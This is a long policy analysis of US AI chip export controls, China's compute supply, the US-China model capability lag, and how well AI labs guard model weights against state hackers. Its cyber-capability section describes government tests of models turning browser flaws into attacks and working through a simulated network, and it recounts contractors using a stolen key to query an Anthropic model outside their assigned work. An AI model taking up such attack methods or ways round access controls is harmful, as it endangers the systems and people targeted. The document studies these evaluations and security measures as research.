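The table uses ChinaTalk's figures throughout. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling would raise the total to about 3 million.

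The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimates how much compute China's AI companies would need for the models they train and serve, and also gets 2.8 million. Its author had not seen the first result, but admits to a lot of guesswork and thinks both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. China's industry ministry has also published a total, 1,882 exaflops in April 2026, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). Nobody can compare this total with the other figures without knowing the precision of the arithmetic, because many chips run twice as fast when each number has half as many bits.

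Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5 to 14 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled and rented chips, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated from customs records that about 10 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, and 72 per cent in the United States. ChinaTalk also counts rented chips and puts China's share at 14 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents then in existence.

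The last measure is the right one for judging what Chinese developers can do. Seventy-two per cent of 20 million is 14.4 million, so the United States had about five times as much compute as China could use. With ChinaTalk's range, the ratio is between three and eight. These ratios slightly overstate the US advantage, because some of the chips in the United States have foreign users, including Chinese ones.

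Without smuggling or renting, Chinese developers would have had 1.36 million H100-equivalents, and the American advantage would have been more than tenfold. Smuggling and renting therefore roughly halved that advantage. By the earlier formula for lag, cutting a rival's disadvantage from tenfold to fivefold shortens its lag by about five months if methods improve at their historical pace. Critics of the controls can cite this reduction as evidence of failure, but a fivefold gap remained, which supporters can cite as evidence that the controls work.

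The gap in chips that each country acquires probably widened in 2026. Huawei's 880,000, about 89,000 H200s and the 620,000 that may have come through suspicious trade add up to about 1.6 million. Nvidia's expected output that year is 23 million, more than all the AI compute sold in the previous four years, and most of it goes to the United States. Google's chips are additional, and Broadcom, which helps make them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Only a very large increase in renting could have kept China from falling further behind.

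### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Remote access was the largest route by which restricted computing power reached Chinese developers, and the only legal one. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on it on 16 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing remote access into line with the rules on shipping chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, which arose partly from his ties to Alice Huang of Megaspeed. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

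The rule controls the chips, not the rental itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The requirement applies worldwide and also covers customers based in Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is covered too. A data centre also can't buy chips for a permitted customer and later switch them to a Chinese one.

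"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million, at one data centre or several that work as a unit. That is about 750 H100s, or 220 B300s, enough to fill three of Nvidia's large racks. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the old Diffusion framework, would take 750 H100s about 12 years at 35 per cent of their rated speed. Chinese companies would have to split their rentals among nearly 1,400 unconnected data centres to keep renting a million H100-equivalents without a licence. The threshold therefore rules out frontier training but allows small experiments. It also allows enough computing power for a hacking team, since on the earlier assumptions 750 H100s could run more than 5,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3.

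A second part of the rule deals with smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees an unusual risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, though their suppliers must report the shipments. The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to assume that chips they make for unapproved designers are unrestricted.

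Finally, the rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion framework, including its unenforced control on model weights. This was the only general US export control on weights, and the United States has dropped it while tightening its rules on chips.

If the rule stopped all large rentals and nothing took their place, Chinese developers would lose about a third of their compute, and the American advantage in compute would grow from five times to almost eight times. But other sources of compute will probably take their place. When the US government blocked the H20 in 2025, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in about three months. Data centres that lose Chinese tenants may sell their chips, and some of those could go to China. The Chinese government might also become more interested in H200s.

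Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This keeps the chips where American officials can find them but does not reduce the compute available to Chinese developers.

Congress could go further than the Bureau. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation and name two pending bills. The Remote Access Security Act, which concerns rented chips, could settle whether export law can directly control the renting out of computing power. The Bureau said for years that it could not. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking tools, so it bears on Chinese production, which the November rule hardly touches.

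The threat of enforcement has had some effect. Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and banks have put loans on hold. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

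These companies are reacting without yet knowing how strict the Bureau will be. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If the Bureau grants most of these licences, little will change except that the US government will learn how much compute Chinese companies rent. If it refuses them, a sharp rise in the price of smuggled chips inside China would mean that Chinese companies were short of compute and that smugglers could not make up the loss. If the price stays flat while the gaps in Malaysian and Indonesian customs records grow, chips that were rented to Chinese companies are probably being smuggled to them instead.

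## How far behind Chinese developers are, and how much of it is due to chips

In the first half of 2026, the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the measure. Chip controls probably account for two to four months of that. The size of the lag is much better known than its causes, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with all the chips they wanted to buy.

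### Counting the months

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. The shortest lag was four months and the longest was 14, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

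A later comparison, for January to May 2026, is between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months, but its test is lenient. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the results and counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag is six months. Open models were 8 points behind on average, which is about seven months of progress at the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch AI has found for the frontier.

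The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from school exams. It gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score, and looks for the scores that best explain which models solved which tasks:

odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400)

A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, against 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged V4 to be roughly level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

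Part of the difference between four months and eight comes from where the count starts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, then more than eight months old, had scored slightly lower (150.0), and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old, had scored higher (153.5). Epoch AI counts from when an American model first did better, which gives five months. Counting from the release of the model that Kimi matched, as CAISI did with V4, gives eight. Both methods are reasonable, because the best American score hardly rose after GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro came out.

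### Why public benchmarks flatter Chinese models

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its own tests before seeing any results, and some of them use questions that developers can't see in advance.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
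| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Chosen by CAISI from a training site | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Not public | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly secret | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 is close to Opus 4.6 on the three public tests and beats it at mathematics. On the other three it is 14 to 17 points behind. Epoch AI has seen the same pattern and suspects that developers of open models tune them more for public benchmarks. But the public tests are also easier, and a test on which every model scores above 90 per cent can't show much of a gap. Either way, an index built from public benchmarks will tend to understate the lag.

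DeepSeek's written claims about V4 were more modest than its choice of tests. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), quotes the company's estimate, from its technical paper, that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months".

The easy tests also explain some of the smallest published gaps. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. Percentages like these shrink as all the models approach full marks. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, V4 is only 6 points behind GPT-5.5 but gets two and a half times as many questions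 wrong.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the lag look shorter still in July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's web design tests and ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count in scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

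Government testers got a different result when they tested K3's hacking ability. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI gave each model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at such work. But K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

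The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it six and seven times.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them. K3's overall hacking score is also based on one set of 41 tasks. Still, the gap is large for a model that was said to have erased the American lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

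The UK institute has measured how many months slightly older Chinese models lag in hacking. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to work through many steps.

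In *Red Lines*, a report from the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) argues that policymakers should care less about the lag and more about what Chinese models can do. He wrote in June that several of them could handle routine security tests but needed human guidance for complicated attacks, and he expected that to change during 2026. A month later, K3 completed its one full attack on the simulated network. Remler is right that a dangerous ability does not become safe because an American model is better. But chip controls should still be judged by the lag, since they are meant to delay Chinese developers.

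All these comparisons use models that companies have released or let outsiders test. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), said in January 2026 that the gap might be widening, because American companies have many models they have not released, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Chinese companies must also have unreleased models, so the real lag differs from the public one only if one side holds its models back longer. Nobody outside the companies knows how long each side waits, but if American developers typically used a model internally for four months before release and Chinese developers for one, the real lag would be three months longer than the public one.

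### The DeepSeek V3 and R1 episode

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version further trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. People on both sides of the argument over chip controls have cited both models since.

According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the final training run used 2,048 H800 chips for about 57 days, or 2.79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to the widely reported $5.6 million. The calculation is believable. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which implies that each chip did about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is a third of its rated speed, a good but realistic rate.

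The costs left out of the $5.6 million matter more. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, and the price of buying the chips. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at MiniMax and Z.ai (12 to 23 per cent), the research compute behind V3 would have cost $25 million to $45 million. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. The 2,048 chips used for V3's final run would be 4 per cent of that total.

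Critics of the controls point out that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, got close to the American frontier with chips that Nvidia had deliberately slowed down. Its R1 model scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, which were four months and one month old when R1 was released. Jin and colleagues cite R1 as evidence that China can innovate under constraint.

Supporters reply that the controls had not really started to work. H800s calculated as fast as H100s, and before the rules changed in October 2023, Chinese customers had legally bought over a hundred times as many such chips as the V3 run used. Supporters therefore think the episode shows that Washington wrote the first rule badly. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says that DeepSeek also trained on restricted chips and extracted abilities from American models. If either is true, V3 and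 R1 are even weaker evidence of what a company can do with only the chips it is allowed.

On the controls, the supporters' reply is the stronger of the two, and DeepSeek's later record fits it. V3.2, released in December 2025, was slightly below the level OpenAI's o3 had reached more than seven months earlier, and CAISI put V4 eight months behind in the spring of 2026. DeepSeek's lag therefore roughly doubled after R1, as one would expect if the company was relying on old chips while its American rivals bought new ones. But a company can fall behind for many reasons, and Moonshot had overtaken DeepSeek by late 2025, when CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model.

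### Signs of a shortage

Chinese developers often blame chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Remler quotes Z.ai as saying it was "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference". At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Speakers at the conference said American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger. That is well above the fivefold national gap estimated from chip counts, though a gap that large could exist between some pairs of companies.

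One analyst thought these executives were complaining to persuade Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). But the Chinese government wants to hear that the country can manage without American technology, so admitting that it can't carries some risk.

Their actions are better evidence. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *US-Chinese AI model*, a Mexican university's summary of a South China Morning Post article, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026 because it had run out of compute. A company eager for revenue doesn't turn customers away to make a political point. But K3 had just become famous, and any company might run short of compute when demand jumps that suddenly. The shortage was also of chips for inference, so it affects the lag only if it takes chips away from research.

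Chinese chips have also caused delays. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and that it went back to Nvidia's for training. The problems were with software and reliability. For most developers, the bigger problem is that they "can't get the volume" from Chinese chipmakers, as the consultant Paul Triolo put it in an Egypt Independent report.

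Training runs tell a more complicated story. Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known models are:

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | 139 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 350 | 139 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
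| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

The figure for GPT-5 is speculative and most of the others are approximate, but the differences are too large for the uncertainty to matter much. Chinese developers seem to be short of compute. Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter of the compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier, and the compute behind the Chinese runs in the table hardly grew in a year.

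Yet 10,000 H100s running at 35 per cent of their rated speed could have trained Kimi K2.5 in 19 days, and China had access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. The biggest Chinese companies could do much larger runs. The House Select Committee on the CCP mentions reports that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200s in Malaysia. By the same arithmetic, those could do a training run the size of GPT-5's in less than a month. Chinese developers have therefore kept their final training runs small at least partly by choice, probably because they need the rest of their chips to run experiments and serve customers. A general chip shortage would affect those uses most.

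The table also shows that compute is an unreliable measure of capability. Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored about the same. R1 was trained to reason, and Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 may not fully reflect that kind of training, but a gap that large still shows that good methods can make up for a lot of compute.

### Other reasons for the lag

The most obvious alternative explanation is that Chinese companies have less money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital, especially at start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Anthropic, a much younger company, was already spending on compute at a rate of $22 billion a year by mid-2026. So Chinese companies might well have bought fewer chips than American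 ones even without export controls. But the two causes are hard to separate, because investors have less reason to give billions to a company that can't spend the money on chips.

Talent seems a less likely cause. Even the House Select Committee on the CCP, which is critical of China, says the country has some of the best AI engineers in the world. Data may matter more. Remler notes that Chinese rules require developers to screen their training data for copyright, personal information and political content. Screening must take time and remove some useful text, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

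Developers with free access to chips have sometimes been as far behind as Chinese ones. Meta could buy as many chips as it could afford, but its Llama 4 Maverick scored only 133 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025. An updated DeepSeek V3 had scored 137 less than two weeks earlier, and o3 scored 147 later that month. The French company Mistral, which faced no chip controls but had much less money than Meta, released a model in May 2025 that scored 135, below the four-month-old R1. Most developers are behind OpenAI, and most of those that are behind face no export controls.

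Meta's later progress supports the other side. A year later its Muse Spark scored 155, a level the leading American companies had reached only two months before. Kimi K2.6, released the same month, was five to eight months behind. Meta had spent enormous sums that year on chips and on hiring researchers. A Chinese company with the same money could have hired the researchers but could not legally have imported the chips.

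### The missing comparison

Epoch AI's index can't be used to compare the lag before and after the controls, because its data start in January 2023, three months after the first rule on AI chips and weeks after the release of ChatGPT. An earlier lag would mean little anyway, because hardly anybody in China was trying to build a rival to GPT-4 before then.

The trend since then is ambiguous. The Chinese lag fell from its peak of 14 months in May 2024, and the UK institute found that the hacking lag of open models shrank in 2026. But Epoch AI's four-month lag for open models is slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. The lag might have vanished without the controls, so critics are wrong to say that a lag this short proves the controls failed. But supporters can't prove that it would have vanished.

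A month of lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be. The best score on the index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A seven-month lag is now a gap of about 8 points, up from about 4 at the old pace. Chinese developers who stay seven months behind are therefore improving much faster than before, but still falling further behind in capability.

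Comparing compute avoids the problem of the missing baseline but depends on an estimate of how much each chip contributes. With a fivefold American advantage and methods improving at their historical pace, the earlier formula predicts a lag of about 11 months, but the measured lag is nearer seven. The difference may be due to distillation from American models, which Remler considers the most important of China's countermeasures, or to the speed with which good methods spread. Whatever the cause, the measured lag reflects the combined effect of the controls and the ways around them.

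Developers' complaints show where a chip shortage hurts, which no index can. But a company that says it needs more chips can't say how many months it would have gained by having them, and American developers want more chips too.

### How many months to credit to the controls

Roughly estimating how much the controls add to the lag requires knowing how much more compute Chinese developers would have had without them, and how much each extra doubling of compute would have shortened the lag.

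Chinese companies' orders are the best clue to how much compute they would have without export controls. By January 2026 they had reportedly ordered two million or more H200s, which would have raised their compute from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 4.8 million and cut the American advantage from about fivefold to threefold. Some companies may have ordered more than they needed in order to get a fair share. Others would surely have bought more if they had been free to since 2022, and China's own factories would have made more chips if they could have bought any equipment they wanted.

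For the second number, the historical pace of progress implies that each doubling of China's compute shortens the lag by 4.8 months. The measured lag suggests a smaller effect of about three months per doubling, if a fivefold compute gap, or about 2.4 doublings, produces a seven-month lag.

| Extra compute without controls (H100-equivalents) | American advantage | Months due to controls, at 3 per doubling | Months due to controls, at 4.8 per doubling |
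|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.8 times | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 million | 3.0 times | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 million | 2.1 times | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The middle row gives the estimate of two to four months. Even the lower column may overstate the effect, because it assumes that the difference in compute explains the whole lag, and companies also fall behind for other reasons, as Meta and Mistral have. If compute explained only half of the lag, the middle row would give little more than one month. An effect of zero is hard to believe, since developers who turn away customers and rent chips in Malaysia would then have gained nothing from two million more chips. An effect of more than six months is nearly as hard to believe, because China would then have matched the United States with less than half its compute.

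By the same arithmetic, tighter controls could add about as much again to the lag. Ending all large rentals abroad would add two to three months if nothing replaced them, and ending smuggling as well would bring the total to three to five months. Loosening controls to allow the export of three million H200s, which CFR warns would help Chinese developers close the gap, would shorten the lag by three to five months.

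Some commentators already expect a longer lag. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months, and Parekh (2026), in a newsletter, describes the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine. These figures are close to the lag calculated for an end to chip rentals. But both writers also factor in a crackdown on distillation, so chip controls would explain only part of the longer lag. Anthropic's hope of a lead of 12 to 24 months depends even more on limiting distillation, because even a 12-month lead would be hard to achieve with chip controls alone.

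Any effect of the November 2026 rule on rented chips will take time to appear. Data centres have until February to get licences for their existing Chinese customers, and Chinese companies have probably already done most of the training for the models they will release in the next few months. If the lag grows sharply before mid-2027, the crackdown on distillation or a burst of American progress is a more likely cause than the loss of rented chips.

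## Whether model weights can be kept from a state thief

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep most criminals from stealing their model weights, but they can't count on stopping a leading state's hackers. There seems to be no publicly known case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but a theft could have happened without becoming public, because the thief would leave the original in place and have good reason to keep quiet.

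### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. It attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' defences, told the newspaper they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the report. Zougkalas (2026) adds in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that the concern extends to sensitive research data as well as the models.

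SL3 should be enough to stop criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees, but not the standard operations of a leading state's hackers.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outsiders may well have missed some of its defences, though they may also have missed weaknesses. But the company's own account of its security fits the rating. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it designed its protections to stop most attackers who don't work for a state. It excludes state hackers who exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 does cover employees with real access, so Anthropic is by its own description aiming slightly below that level.

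These exclusions remained six months later. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's next report, says Anthropic believes that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop such attackers. Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including a rule that a second employee must approve any request for access and a limit on how fast data can leave the network. The August report has caveats on six of the ten, but the company blacked them out.

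Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its own standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the standard ought to cover people at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose data centres run Anthropic's models. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of the company's safety policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic probably meets the standard if the standard leaves out sophisticated insiders.

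OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for a team that watches the company's own staff. These measures make it harder to plant or recruit a spy, but they are little evidence of how well either company protects the machines that hold the weights.

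### What the known incidents show

An intruder got into an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and read staff discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. It told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, who learned of the breach from The New York Times in July 2024. The newspaper reported that the intruder had not reached the systems that held the models.

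In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors could query it but did not get its weights. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning about the intrusion from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The incident is more reassuring about Anthropic's ability to stop a known intrusion than about its ability to detect one.

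Spies have also targeted AI companies' offices and staff. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, which could pick up research ideas but not terabytes of weights. Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that states or competitors might pressure employees after they join. Someone hired under a false identity could become the kind of insider that Anthropic says it can't reliably stop.

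### How much the absence of known thefts proves

If thefts happen at random, the chance that none has become public is:

chance of no known case = e^−(thefts a year × chance that the public learns of each × years)

OpenAI released GPT-4 about 3.7 years ago. Over that period, the formula gives:

| Chance that the public learns of a theft | No known case, with one theft a year | No known case, with one theft every five years |
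|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 93% |
| 50% | 16% | 69% |
| 90% | 4% | 51% |

The lack of known cases is good evidence against yearly theft if the public would hear about half of all thefts. If it would hear about only a tenth, having no known cases is nearly as likely with a theft every year as with one every five years. The lower figure seems more realistic for a skilled intelligence service, because a company may never notice the theft and has commercial reasons not to announce it if it does. Its government may also want to keep the thief from learning what investigators have found.

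The performance of Chinese models provides some indirect evidence. If Chinese developers were getting new American weights every three months, they should be about three months behind on average, by the earlier calculation. They are four to eight months behind, so frequent theft on their behalf looks unlikely, though an occasional theft would be hard to detect in these figures. The lag would also be unaffected if an intelligence service stole a model and used it only for its own hacking.

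Past thefts are a poor guide to future ones because the weights are becoming more valuable. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that GPT-4's weights would do little for China, but few would say the same of Mythos. According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic expects theft to become more tempting as the company checks customers' identities more carefully and makes distillation harder. Its weights are also spreading to more data centres, some less well defended than others.

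### What SL4 and SL5 would require

Rosen says in Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) that developers would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, check their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. They would also need the extra layers of defence that RAND calls for at each security level.

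Limiting how much data can leave the data centre is an unusually promising defence because the weights file is so large. A data centre that answers customers' questions mostly sends out text, which takes up very little space. On the earlier assumptions, 100 H100s running a model the size of Kimi K3 produce about 30,000 tokens a second, or 0.12 megabytes a second at four bytes per token. A developer could physically limit outgoing data to about that rate without slowing customers down.

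| Chips sharing one limit | Normal output per second | Time to send out 1.56 terabytes at the full limit | Time at 1% of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 megabytes | 5 months | 41 years |
| 100,000 | 120 megabytes | 3.6 hours | 15 days |

A thief who used the full limit would crowd out customers' answers and soon attract attention, so the last column is the better guide. Limits on small groups of machines would make copying the weights over the network almost hopeless, while a single limit for a large data centre would only slow the thief. Neither kind of limit would stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, so the developer would still need guards and encryption.

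This helps explain why RAND is more optimistic about running models securely than about training them securely. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed data centres designed to protect models from the most advanced states. These would divide the system into strictly separated parts, connect the parts with devices that let data flow only one way, and use mathematical proofs to check critical components. RAND says such centres "can be built today with proven technologies" and recommends them for national security and emergency response.

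A thief who can't get into a secure inference centre can instead target the place where the developer trained the model, which also holds the newest and most valuable models. Training is much harder to isolate than inference, because researchers constantly change the code and large amounts of data move between machines.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a first version of a standard for defending the whole process. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose more than 50 participants include decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security officials, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. One problem in the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* is whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in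 a row. If nobody can, staff may have to carry large amounts of data between sites on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several data centres. The task force also doesn't know whether AI chips with the necessary security features will be ready in time.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods designed for office networks may fail at the speeds at which AI chips exchange data. Shutting down 100,000 H100s to contain an intruder would also cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, so a manager who receives an ambiguous warning has a strong reason to keep them running.

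### How long it would take and what it would cost

The SL5 Task Force's goal is to make state-proof security possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which means doing the slow work on buildings and chips beforehand.

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he saw no plausible way to achieve state-proof security within about two years without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar. He had just helped remove what many people took to be Anthropic's commitment to such security for its future models, which gave him a reason to present the goal as out of reach. But the task force, which has an incentive to be optimistic, doesn't expect to achieve it much sooner.

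*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that security features are cheaper to include when a data centre is built than to add later, and that some cannot be added later at all. Companies are building data centres very fast, and IAPS finds that the new ones are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. Any that open without the necessary features will be vulnerable for years or need expensive rebuilding.

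The largest drawback of strong security is probably slower research. Suppose that security prevents one theft a year, and that the thief would have improved each stolen model at half the leader's pace. By the earlier table, preventing the thefts raises the average American lead from five months to eight. But if security slows American research by 10 per cent and China keeps its own pace, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months every year, which cancels the three-month gain after two and a half years.

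If security halves the pace of research, the gain is gone in only six months. A developer can therefore accept a good deal of disruption while it installs new defences, but should be wary of measures that permanently slow its researchers. The calculation leaves out the danger of the stolen model itself, which could justify a greater slowdown.

### Whether it is worth trying

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the half-joking term "security doomers" for people who think AI developers can't keep states out, or would have to slow down too much for the effort to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, he concedes much of their case. An attacker needs to succeed only once and has many possible ways in. Chinese hackers stole millions of applications for American security clearances, and the United States and Israel sabotaged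 Iran's Natanz uranium plant even though Iran had worked hard to protect it. AI companies also depend on many foreign researchers, so they can't simply require everyone to have a security clearance.

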